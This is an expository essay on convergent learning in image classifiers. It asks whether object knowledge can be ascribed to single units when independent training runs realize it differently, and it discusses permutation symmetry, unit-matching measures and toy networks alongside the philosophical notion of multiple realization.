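# Convergent learning and multiple realization: whether object knowledge can belong to a part of a vision network when each training run builds it differently

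## Training runs, object features and the argument from different realizations

Convergent learning occurs when independently trained neural networks learn the same features. Li, Yosinski and colleagues introduced the term in *Convergent Learning* (2015), where they trained several networks and compared the features each had learned. Vision networks that differ only in their random starting weights reach nearly the same accuracy and share some features, but one network may have a part that another lacks. Philosophers use the term multiple realization for cases where different inner workings produce the same capacity. They have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly using the example of pain and brains.

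Researchers often say that some part of a vision network detects, represents or knows about cars. If a second network recognizes cars just as well without such a part, it is unclear whether the claim was true of the first.

### Image classifiers and training runs

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "car" or "bicycle". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of many simple computing elements, called units, arranged in layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes how units work. Each unit has a number called its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation from the layer below by the weight of the connection (positive or negative), adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns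 negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The bottom layer holds the colour values of the pixels, the top layer holds the label scores, and the layers in between are called hidden layers.

Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional. A neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small window of the picture, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. The neurons that share one set of weights form a channel. "Unit" means either a single neuron in an ordinary layer or a whole channel in a convolutional one. A stack of many such layers can build lines from edges, shapes from lines, and eventually objects from shapes.

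The network's weights start out random. A training program then feeds in labelled pictures, compares the scores with the right answers, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It often repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. One complete training is called a training run, and two runs are independent if neither influences the other. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures.

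A feature is a property of the image, such as the presence of a wheel, that some pattern of activity in the network tracks. The pattern can be the activation of one unit or a weighted sum over several units, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call a direction. They examined the classifier InceptionV1 more or less unit by unit and found a car unit in one of its later-middle layers. The unit's incoming weights favour windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

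### Why a unit's number means nothing across runs

There is no reason to expect unit 17 in one trained network to do the same job as unit 17 in a network from another run. Units 17 and 40 in any layer can be swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the scores the network gives any picture, because the next layer still adds up the same products, only in a different order.

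Permutation symmetry means that reordering a network's hidden units, together with their weights, doesn't change its output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general form for a network y = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights into and out of the hidden units and σ is the activation function. If P reorders the hidden units, W₁ becomes PW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂P⁻¹. Because σ acts on each unit separately and in the same way, σ(PW₁x) equals Pσ(W₁x), so P and P⁻¹ cancel and y stays the same.

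A layer of n units has n! orderings (n × (n−1) × … × 1), as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes, and a network's total is the product across its layers. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculated this total for some standard designs in *Git Re-Basin*. A plain network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional classifier, has about 10^55109, while the observable universe has about 10^82 atoms. Channels can be reordered in the same way as single neurons, according to *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025), but the positions inside a filter cannot, because reordering them gives a different filter.

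The random seed alone determines which of these orderings a run ends up in, as Ainsworth and colleagues point out. A unit's index therefore carries no information from one run to another, and anyone comparing two runs must first work out which units correspond. The usual tool is one-to-one matching, which pairs each unit of one network with a different unit of the other to maximize total similarity. If two runs differed only in ordering, matching would find a perfect partner for every unit.

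### What a claim about a part adds

A recognitional capacity is the ability to tell objects of a kind from others across varied images. A network with this capacity for cars can recognize one from the side or from above, near or far, or in the corner of the frame. The images must include new ones, because large networks can memorize the label of every training picture, even when the labels are random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on connectionism also reports this result. The capacity belongs to the network as a whole, which takes in pictures and produces labels.

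A component-level ascription is the claim that a component of a network knows or represents an object. This is a stronger claim than "this unit responds to cars". The component can be a unit, a group of units, a direction or subspace of a layer's activity, or a layer.

Neuroscientists have long dealt with the gap between what a neuron responds to and what it represents. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, observes that they usually take a neuron to represent whatever makes it fire most, and he gives an example where this doesn't settle what is represented. A photograph of a landscape on a computer screen strongly activates V1, the first visual area of the cortex. From that alone, one could call V1 a detector of screens, of scenes, or of edges. A region further along the visual pathway was named the "fusiform face area" because it responded more to faces than to other things,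 but Gauthier and colleagues later found that it also became active when car experts looked at cars. The same problem arises in artificial networks. Olah and colleagues found that one InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The unit does respond to cars, but it would be odd to say that the network keeps its knowledge of cars there.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a component represents a property:

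- **Information:** the component's activity varies with the property, so that one can read the property off it. In practice researchers train a probe, a small extra classifier that sees only those activations.
- **Use:** the network draws on that information to do its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the component can get it wrong, and its getting it wrong helps to explain the network's mistakes.

Harding had language models in mind, but nothing in the criteria depends on words. Harding offers them as building blocks, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. They concern what parts of a system do, so a unit can meet them even in a network that has no beliefs or experiences.

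Use is the criterion that a strongly responding component can most easily fail. For example, a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero may track the presence of cars perfectly, yet adding it to a network leaves every output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) analyses this change among others. Testing for use requires an intervention, most simply ablation, which removes the component's contribution to see how the output changes. Saying that a component has object knowledge therefore means claiming at least that it carries the information and that the network uses it.

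### Multiple realization

A capacity is multiply realized when systems that have it differ in kind in their relevant inner workings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the idea in the philosophy of mind to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 that pain is not identical to any one physical kind. His reason was that octopuses and humans can both be in pain, although their nervous systems probably share no single physical state that could be pain. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro later defined multiple realization as two systems performing the same function in different ways, where the difference is relevant to the function. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do not count as two realizations, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. Polger and Shapiro also warn that two systems' behaving the same way does not establish that they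 have the same function. Whether systems count as the same or different also depends a good deal on grain, meaning how finely one describes them. Anyone who describes the function coarsely and the machinery finely will find multiple realization nearly everywhere.

Two networks that differ only in the order of their units are like the two corkscrews. It is harder to tell whether two real training runs differ more seriously than that, and it helps to look at a case small enough to work out by hand.

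### A wheel and a window

Suppose each picture is described by only two numbers, w and v. The number w is +1 if the picture has a wheel and −1 if it doesn't, and v is defined the same way for a window. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Two networks, A and B, each have two hidden units with no activation function, so every unit is a weighted sum.

- Network A has the hidden units w and v. It computes car = w + v and bicycle = w − v.
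- Network B has the hidden units (w + v)/√2 and (w − v)/√2. It multiplies each by √2 to get the car score and the bicycle score.

Since √2 × (w + v)/√2 is just w + v, and likewise for the bicycle, the outputs agree on every possible picture.

| Wheel, window | A's units | B's units | Car score | Bicycle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| yes, no | 1, −1 | 0, 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
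| no, yes | −1, 1 | 0, −1.41 | 0 | −2 |
| no, no | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 | −2 | 0 |

The car score reaches 2 only when there is both a wheel and a window, and the bicycle score reaches 2 only for a wheel without a window. B has a single car unit, whose activation is proportional to the car score. A has no car unit; its wheel unit is as active for a bicycle as for a car, and its window unit is equally active with or without a wheel beneath the window.

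We can try to match the units by their correlations. All four have mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between two of them is the average of their product. For A's wheel unit and B's car unit, that is the average of w(w + v)/√2. The average of w² is 1, and the average of wv is 0 because the coin flips are independent, so the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three pairs have correlations of the same size, one of them negative. Each unit therefore shares half of its variance (0.71² = 0.5) with its best match in the other network, and reordering the units cannot improve on this.

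Ablation also distinguishes the networks. Setting B's car unit to zero makes the car score zero for every picture and leaves the bicycle score unchanged. Setting A's wheel unit to zero damages both scores, since the car score becomes v and the bicycle score becomes −v. B's car unit therefore carries the information about cars, and the network uses it. The unit can also misrepresent. If a bicycle leans against a wall under a window, the picture contains a wheel and a window, so the unit reaches its maximum even though there is no car.

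The example is one case of a general fact about networks with two layers of weights and no activation function, which Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study in *Not all solutions are created equal*. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing the incoming weights W₁ with QW₁ and the outgoing weights W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged. A becomes B when Q has the rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Reordering the units is the special case in which Q is a permutation matrix, and there are infinitely many other choices of Q. To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the hidden activity for a set of items, plotted as points, forms the outline of an elephant, while the network still solves its task perfectly.

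Training that favours small weights would not favour A over B. Braun and colleagues show that requiring the smallest possible weights rules out the elephant but still allows the hidden activity to be rotated and reflected. A and B differ only in this way, and the squares of the weights add up to 6 in both.

Real classifiers have activation functions, which limit how much the hidden units can change without changing the network's function. If the hidden units have a ReLU and both networks are shown a wheel without a window, A's units become 1 and 0, giving a car score of 1, while B's become 0 and 1.41, giving a car score of 0. The two no longer compute the same function, so this form of the swap from A to B doesn't work in a ReLU network. Theiss and colleagues worked out which changes are still possible in networks with one hidden layer: adding units whose effects cancel, duplicating a unit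 and dividing its contribution among the copies, or rescaling units. With enough spare units, two networks with exactly the same function can differ almost completely in which inputs produce similar hidden activity. But when ReLU networks are related by these changes, every version has at least one unit for each switching boundary (the line between inputs that turn a unit on and inputs that leave it off) on which the function depends. The toy example therefore shows that networks with exactly the same function can have mismatched units, but it probably exaggerates how freely the mismatch arises.

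InceptionV1 contains something like both arrangements. Olah and colleagues found no unit devoted to cars in the layer after the one with the car unit. The car feature there is spread over several units that respond mainly to dogs, an arrangement they call superposition.

### The argument

The doubt about component-level ascriptions can now take the form of an argument about two independent runs.

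1. The runs have the same capacity.
2. No component of one corresponds to a component of the other.
3. If a component carried the knowledge, its counterpart would recur wherever the capacity does.
4. So no component carries it.

The argument is valid. Suppose a component of one network carried the knowledge of cars. The other network also has the capacity, so by (3) it would contain a counterpart, but by (2) it contains none. Anyone who holds that a car unit carries this knowledge therefore has to reject a premise.

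When the argument is applied to A and B, premise (1) holds exactly. Premise (2) holds if "component" means "unit" and a correlation of 0.71 is too low to count as correspondence. The argument then implies that B's car unit does not carry B's knowledge of cars. This is strange, because the unit's activation is the car score up to a constant, and removing the unit destroys that score and nothing else. The argument therefore contains an error, which could come from two places.

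One is premise (3), which goes well beyond Putnam's argument. He concludes that pain is not identical to any one physical kind, but it does not follow that nothing in a human brain realizes human pain. The case for (3) has to come from explanation. A component that exists only because of one random seed explains very little about why networks of this sort recognize cars. It is fair to demand such an explanation from a general theory of car recognition, but less clear why a claim about B alone should have to provide one.

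The other is premise (2), because directions are components too. Network A has no car unit, but it has a car direction, the equal mix of its two units. Removing that direction from A's activity makes the car score zero for every picture and leaves the bicycle score at w − v, exactly as removing B's car unit does. The weights that lead to A's car score pick out only the equal mix, so the criterion of use partly answers the objection that directions are too easy to find, since A's layer also contains one for 3w + v and for any other mix.

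Four views differ over these premises. Those who think the same units recur across training runs reject (2), because they expect most of the units that matter to have a counterpart once matching has undone the reordering. Those who think the networks share a subspace or a geometry also reject (2). They concede that single units don't match, but look for the correspondence in directions, subspaces or the pattern of similarities between images. Those who think only the whole network has the knowledge accept all three premises and the conclusion. Those who think each network has its own knowing part accept (1) and can accept (2), but reject (3).

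All four tend to assume premise (1), but equal test scores do not establish it. Theiss and colleagues trained tiny ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. From different random starts, they got six distinct networks that all solve it. These fall into two families that compute different functions, and their hidden activity is nearly uncorrelated between families. Even on a task with four possible inputs, then, two runs could both score perfectly without having learned to do the same thing.

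## How units are matched across runs, and how many find a partner

The same unit number can refer to unrelated units in different runs, so researchers match units by their activity. Two units correspond to the extent that they respond alike to the same images. The usual procedure, which goes back to Li and colleagues, has three steps.

1. Show both networks the same images and record the activation of every unit in the chosen layer. A neuron in an ordinary layer gives one number per image, and a channel in a convolutional layer gives one number for each position in the image.
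2. Take every pair made up of a unit i from the first network and a unit j from the second, and compute the correlation of their activations: c_ij = E[(x_i − μ_i)(y_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j). Here x_i and y_j are the activations, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and E is the average over all images and positions. The results fill a table with a row for each unit of the first network and a column for each unit of the second.
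3. Use the table to pair the units.

Dividing by the standard deviations removes differences in how strongly units respond, which can be large. In one of Li and colleagues' networks, a unit that responded to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two other networks averaged about 27.

There are two common ways to pair the units. Semi-matching pairs each unit in the first network with its most correlated unit in the second, even if several units share a partner. One-to-one matching doesn't allow sharing. The two methods can produce very different results, as in this made-up table for networks with three units each.

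| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| a₃ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Semi-matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, and a₃ with b₂, for an average correlation of 0.8. One-to-one matching has to pair a₂ with b₃, and their correlation of only 0.2 lowers the average to 0.6. Semi-matching doesn't show that b₃ has no good counterpart, while one-to-one matching makes a₂ look more unusual than it is.

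Some recent work adds safeguards. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. Here, that rule would keep a₁ with b₁ and a₃ with b₂ and drop the other two units. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) picks the partners on one set of images and measures their correlation on another. Using separate images is sensible because the largest of several hundred correlations is likely to be large partly by luck.

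### Four AlexNets

Li and colleagues trained four networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was a slightly modified AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. On images held back from training, they ranked the correct label first between 58.65% and 58.84% of the time.

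Every convolutional layer had some units with almost perfect counterparts in the other network. The image patches that most activated the two units in each pair looked alike, and the best correlations in conv1 were close to 1. But the correlations fell steadily from there, and many units had no one-to-one match with a correlation above 0.5.

| Layer | Channels | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
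| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

In conv4, only about 30 of the 384 units had a partner by this standard, which is generous because two units with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance. The toy networks A and B from the wheel-and-window example would pass easily, with correlations of 0.71. More generally, an equal mix of n uncorrelated units has a correlation of 1/√n with each of them, so a mixed unit fails the test only if it combines at least four units of the other network. Mixing can therefore explain the poor result in conv4 only if it is extensive.

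Correlation misses relationships that don't follow a straight line, so Li and colleagues also repeated the matching with mutual information. This measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about another's, whatever the shape of the relationship. The results were much the same, with seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 unchanged.

Li and colleagues suspected that some units matched poorly partly because the networks used different numbers of units to cover the same features. Suppose one network covers human faces with six filters and another covers the same range with five. One-to-one matching will pair five of the six well and leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner, as happened to a₂ above. When they grouped units by correlation, they found real cases of this kind. For example, four units in one network and three in another all responded to green objects.

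To allow for such cases, Li and colleagues dropped the pairing and predicted each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units. A penalty on large weights (an L1 penalty, as in LASSO) pushed most of the weights to zero, so the number left measured how many units the prediction needed. In conv2, an average of 2.5 units did almost as well as all 256, with an error of 0.392 compared with 0.372. In conv1, the average was 4.7 units, and the error rose somewhat more, from 0.170 to 0.235. Under the heaviest penalty, which leaves very little to predict with, errors were around 0.5. They concluded that the first two layers mix a local code, in which single units matter enough for different networks to relearn them, with a slightly distributed code, in which small groups of units matter enough to be relearned.

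The method failed in the higher layers. Even with no penalty, the error was 0.434 in conv3, 0.478 in conv4 and 0.484 in conv5. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the networks had learned different things or the fitting had gone wrong. There is some reason to suspect the fitting, because a mild penalty reduced the error in conv4 to 0.423. Any map available with a penalty is also available without one, so the unpenalized fit had missed a better map. The 2015 study therefore shows that most single units in conv4 lack a partner, but it leaves open whether groups of them have one.

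### Matching sets of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for correspondences between sets of units of any size. They represented each unit as a vector of its activations, with one entry per input. The span of a set of units contains every weighted sum of their vectors. They compared spans because the next layer receives only weighted sums. If two sets have the same span, the next layer can get exactly the same information from either.

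A set X from one network and a set Y from the other form an ε-approximate match if two conditions hold:

- for every unit x in X, dist(z_x, span(z_Y)) ≤ ε|z_x|
- for every unit y in Y, dist(z_y, span(z_X)) ≤ ε|z_y|

Here dist is the distance from a vector to the nearest point of the span, and |z| is the vector's length. In the toy networks, A's wheel unit and B's car unit match on their own only if ε is at least 0.71. A's two units together match B's two exactly, with ε = 0, because each network's units are weighted sums of the other's.

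Combining two matches gives another match, so any two layers have a single largest one. To find it, Wang and colleagues started with all the units in both layers, removed any unit that couldn't be reproduced within ε from the other layer's remaining units, and repeated this until no more could be removed. They measured the similarity of the two layers as the share of units that remained. They also looked for simple matches, which can't be broken down into smaller matches. Many simple matches with just one unit from each layer would show that the networks correspond unit by unit.

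Wang and colleagues trained several designs from two families of convolutional classifier, VGG and ResNet, with five runs in each experiment. Some were trained on ImageNet and others on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where accuracy ranged from about 91% to 95%. The similarity was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input, where both networks work from the same pixels and each filter has few parameters. It was sometimes higher near the output too, which they attributed to both networks having to produce the same correct labels. Even in those layers they found very few small matches.

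The test is hard to pass, so this result is not strong evidence that the runs have little in common. For a unit to count as matched at ε = 0.5, its correlation with the best weighted sum of the other network's units has to be at least √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87 (if activations have mean zero). Suppose that 70% of every unit's variance is common to both networks and 30% is private to its own. The distance from each unit's activation vector to the other network's span is then √0.3, or about 0.55, of the vector's length. This is more than 0.5, so every unit fails and the similarity is zero, even though the networks share 70% of their variance. One failure can also cause others, because removing a unit shrinks the span available to the units in the other network.

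Wang and colleagues were unsure whether the networks learn completely different representations or subspace matching is the wrong way to measure similarity.

### What each measure ignores

Any comparison of two layers treats some differences as unimportant. Let X and Y be tables of activations for the same images, with a column for each unit. The three most common measures all look for a matrix Q that makes XQ as close as possible to Y, and then report the average correlation between the columns of XQ and Y. They differ in which matrices they allow. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, arrange them from strict to permissive:

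- A permutation score allows only reordering. This is one-to-one matching, and a high score means that single units respond alike.
- A Procrustes score also allows rotations and reflections. A high score means that the two layers arrange the images in the same geometric shape, whichever directions the units happen to lie along.
- A linear regression score allows any matrix, including ones that stretch or shear the shape. A high score means only that weighted sums of one layer's units can reproduce the other's.

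Other popular measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) and comparisons of similarity matrices, also ignore rotation.

A third toy network, C, shows how the measures can disagree. Its hidden units are w and (w + v)/√2. It computes the car score as √2 times the second unit and the bicycle score as 2w minus the car score, so it gives the same outputs as A and B for every picture.

| Measure | A compared with B | A compared with C |
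|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Procrustes | 1 | 0.92 |
| Linear regression | 1 | 1 |

A and B differ only by a rotation and reflection, so Procrustes alignment matches them exactly. A and C share the wheel unit, which raises their permutation score, but C's two units overlap, unlike A's, and no rotation can remove that difference. The gap between the two scores is therefore often more informative than either score alone. A low permutation score with a high Procrustes score means the networks share a geometry but distribute it differently across their units.

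Wang and colleagues' test is unaffected by linear maps, so it belongs with the most permissive measure here. Its results were so low because it counts a unit only when the fit is very close.

### Soft matching

One-to-one matching needs layers of equal size. Procrustes can get around this by padding the smaller layer with zeros, as *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes, but a unit made of zeros is no use as a partner. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, solved the problem by letting a unit divide itself among several partners. Their score for layers with N_x and N_y units is

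s(X, Y) = max over P of Σ_ij P_ij c_ij

where c_ij is the correlation between unit i of one layer and unit j of the other. The entries of P can't be negative, each row of P has to add up to 1/N_x, and each column has to add up to 1/N_y.

Khosla and Williams explain this as a transport problem. Each unit of the first layer is a warehouse holding 1/N_x of the goods, and each unit of the second is a warehouse with room for 1/N_y. P_ij is the amount sent from warehouse i to warehouse j. All the goods must be shipped, which fills every receiving warehouse, and the best plan sends as much as possible between units that respond alike. If the layers are the same size, splitting a shipment never improves the plan, so the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

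The requirement to fill every warehouse corrects a flaw in semi-matching. Khosla and Williams give the example of two layers, X and Y, with three units each and nothing in common, and a layer Z that contains copies of all six units. Semi-matching gives both X and Y a perfect score against Z, which could lead someone to conclude that X and Y are alike. Under soft matching, each unit of X can send only half its goods to its copy in Z and must send the rest to unrelated units, so the score is 0.5. Semi-matching has this problem whenever the second layer is very wide, because a very wide layer contains something similar to almost any unit.

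### Scores by layer, training stage and type of image

Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of runs of four convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. They applied all three measures to each layer, taking one value per channel from the center of the image. A randomly chosen position gave the same trends. The permutation scores varied widely between the layers of each network:

| Network | Lowest layer | Highest layer |
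|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

All three measures were highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. The permutation scores are averages, so they don't show how many units have a partner, but they do limit how many can. If no matched pair has a negative correlation, a layer with an average of 0.20 can have at most 40% of its units matched above 0.5. At least 60% of the units in ResNet18's worst layer would therefore fail Li and colleagues' standard. After ten years and several better designs, one-to-one matching still works well for edges and colors but poorly in some of the deeper layers, where one would look for a car unit.

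The permissive measures gave much higher scores. Kapoor and colleagues report that alignment in deeper layers stayed above 0.5. This can't be true of every permutation score, so it must refer mainly to the other two measures. Linear regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes, so most of the mismatch left after reordering comes from rotation, and little from stretching or shearing. These scores conflict less than they seem to with Wang and colleagues' near-zero results. If a unit's correlation with its best prediction is 0.5, its activation vector lies about 0.87 of its length from the other network's span, so a layer full of such units would score close to zero on Wang and colleagues' test.

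Some of the agreement comes from the design of the networks and the images themselves, since even untrained networks align to a degree. But training raised the average Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half.

Nearly all of this increase came in the first epoch (the first pass through the training images), well before accuracy peaked. To check whether this was only because the two runs go through the same stages at the same time, Kapoor and colleagues also compared partly trained networks with fully trained ones. Most of the alignment still appeared within the first epoch. They conclude that the agreement comes more from the network's design and the statistics of the images than from the final solution to the task. Networks trained on ImageNet without labels showed the same pattern, which supports this conclusion.

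If that is right, shared geometry can't fully explain why two finished networks are equally good at recognizing cars, because most of that geometry was already shared when both were considerably worse at it. Kapoor and colleagues add that their measures may miss small changes that matter for the task. They also tracked training with Procrustes, which ignores the direction of the units, so the result doesn't show when single units come to match.

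How closely runs align also depends on the type of image. Kapoor and colleagues tested the networks on 17 altered sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes, false colors and added noise. The early layers of different runs stayed about as closely aligned as before, but the deeper layers became less aligned, most of all on the sets where accuracy was lowest. A capacity to recognize objects has to cover varied images, so if deep layers correspond only on ordinary photographs, that is weak evidence that two networks share the parts responsible for the capacity.

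### Letting units go unmatched

When two layers have the same number of units, soft matching still gives every unit a partner, so the sixth face filter is matched to an unrelated unit, as is any unit that is inactive or peculiar to its own run. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) removes this requirement. Each row of P now sums to at most 1/N_x, each column sums to at most 1/N_y, and the whole table sums to s, a chosen number between 0 and 1. With s = 0.6 and layers of equal size, the plan in effect matches the best 60% of units and leaves the rest unmatched.

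In a simulation, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla compared a reference layer of 100 units with two candidate layers. The first contained counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 units of pure noise. The second contained 100 units, only 80 of which had a counterpart in the reference layer. Ordinary soft matching scored the second candidate higher, 0.415 to 0.339, because it had to match the noise units too. Partial matching scored the first higher, 0.715 to 0.645.

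They then compared two runs of ResNet-18, using as a benchmark a slow procedure that removes units one at a time and redoes the matching after each removal. Partial matching identified poorly aligned units almost as well in a single pass. Ranking units by their correlation with their assigned partners worked badly and discarded units that were important to the alignment. A unit's low correlation in a forced pairing may therefore be due more to the pairing than to the unit, which is a reason for caution about one-to-one figures like Li and colleagues'.

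To see what the matched units had in common, the researchers generated the image that most excites each one, starting from an arbitrary picture and adjusting its pixels step by step. The two partners' images were nearly identical among the best-matched 10% of units but had little in common among the worst-matched 10%. Randomly rotating one network's units lowered the alignment even among the best-matched units, so that alignment depends on the units' own directions. The images show what the units respond to most, but they don't establish that the two networks use the units in the same way. Because each group is a fixed 10% of the units, the comparison also doesn't show how many units have nearly identical images or how many have dissimilar ones.

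That number depends on s. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla suggest plotting the total mismatch against the share of units left out and choosing the point where the curve bends most sharply. They call this a heuristic and warn that when the curve has no clear bend, the rule tends to give a value near one end. The share of units without a partner therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of s or of a cutoff such as 0.5.

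There is better evidence about which units have partners. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compared four networks of different designs trained on images, two of them vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It scored each unit on how selective and easy to interpret its responses are, and recorded the unit's highest correlation with any unit in another network. In all twelve comparisons, more interpretable units tended to have closer counterparts. This suggests that a unit that responds only to cars is more likely to have a counterpart in another run than InceptionV1's mixed cat-and-car unit. Superposition produces mixed units like that one, and they can lack partners even if both networks have learned the same features.

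## The view that the same units recur

The best-known case for recurring units comes from Olah and colleagues' 2020 article, which also described InceptionV1's car unit. They proposed that similar features, with similar connections between them, form in different vision networks trained on different tasks, and called this universality. Their main examples came from early layers. Curve detectors each respond to curved edges at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of their window contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, as often happens where an object stands in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues found both kinds in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. The high-low frequency detectors were more striking, because hardly anyone would have thought to look for them. But Olah and colleagues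 had compared only a few features, mostly by eye, and they treated universality as the most speculative of their claims.

Researchers have since searched for recurring units automatically and proved theorems about when units must recur. Li and colleagues had already found in 2015 that many units have no counterpart in other runs. On a defensible version of the view, then, only the units a network needs for its task have to recur, and the rest are mostly surplus or mixtures. If so, premise (2) of the argument from different realizations is false, because the components that matter correspond across runs.

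### Mining for common units

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for units that respond alike in eight very different vision models. Three were image generators, which turn random numbers into pictures. The other five take in pictures, and they included both convolutional networks and vision transformers. One of the five had learned from labels, one from captions and three from images alone. The search compared a generator with one of these five models at a time:

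1. The generator produces 1,600 pictures, and the other model takes them in.
2. The researchers correlate every channel of one model with every channel of the other, whichever layers they are in, after enlarging the smaller activation maps to the size of the larger ones.
3. They keep a pair only if each channel is among the other's five most correlated channels. Such pairs are mutual nearest neighbours.

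To find units common to several models, the researchers compared each of the other models with the generator and kept only the generator units that had a mutual partner in every one. They then grouped duplicate units, which typically left about 50 concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, along with contour, shading and skin tone.

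These models differ in much more than their random seeds. If a hand unit survives changes of design, training method and task, it would be surprising if a new seed removed it, although Dravid and colleagues didn't test that. But their method is good at finding matches and reveals little about how many units lack one. It also sets no minimum correlation, so it will always find a match, because the most similar pair of units in any two networks are each other's nearest neighbours, however weak their similarity. And 50 concepts is not many for models with thousands of channels.

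Dravid and colleagues also warn that correlations can mislead. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, the matched units of two models both responded where the tongue would normally be. The correlation is consistent with two explanations. Both units may represent tongues and have responded in error, which would satisfy Harding's criterion of misrepresentation, or both may track the part of a dog's face where tongues tend to appear.

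### Larger models have more recurring units, but a smaller share

In June 2026, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* used a stricter version of this search, in which two units counted as a match only if each was the other's best match. The vision models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion weights. The number of recurring units R grew as a power law in the total number of units N, R = cN^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share is about 40% of the share in the smaller model. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no such trend, so the search does not produce this pattern in every network.

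The recurring units also became more selective as model size increased. The multimodal model GPT-5.4 examined the 20 images that most activated each unit in one family of models and judged whether the unit was responding to a single coherent feature. The proportion of units judged coherent rose with model size among recurring units and fell among the others. In a language-model example from the same study, the researchers used one neuron's activity to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. A recurring neuron scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and completeness and has a maximum of 1. A non-recurring neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

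The study explains both trends with a simple model in which features compete for units. In the model, the r-th most important feature has an importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. The network has a limited capacity, proportional to N, for isolating features in their own units, and isolating any one feature has diminishing returns. The best use of this capacity is to isolate only features above a cutoff rank, which grows as N^(1/β). The observed exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. As N grows, features well above the cutoff become cleaner and new ones cross it, but an even larger number of minor features stay in superposition. Each network mixes those minor features differently, so the units that carry them don't match.

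This helps the view because it accounts for the unmatched units. But the model assumes that different networks rank features in the same order, which is much of what the view has to establish. The vision comparisons also paired an image generator with a recognition model, not two runs of the same classifier.

### The rotation test

Khosla and Williams compared runs that differed only in their seeds. They asked whether unit axes are privileged, meaning that the directions along individual units are special because of how the network works, or whether different runs learn the same geometry but spread it randomly over their units.

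The test relies on rotation, which can change how well a layer's units match those of another run without changing the layer's geometry. If each run's axes were a random orientation of a shared geometry, rotating one run's activity would give another random orientation, and the units would match as well as before on average.

Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation Q gradually, as Q^α, with α going from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), and recomputed the soft-matching score at each step. For ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, the score fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. It also fell when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

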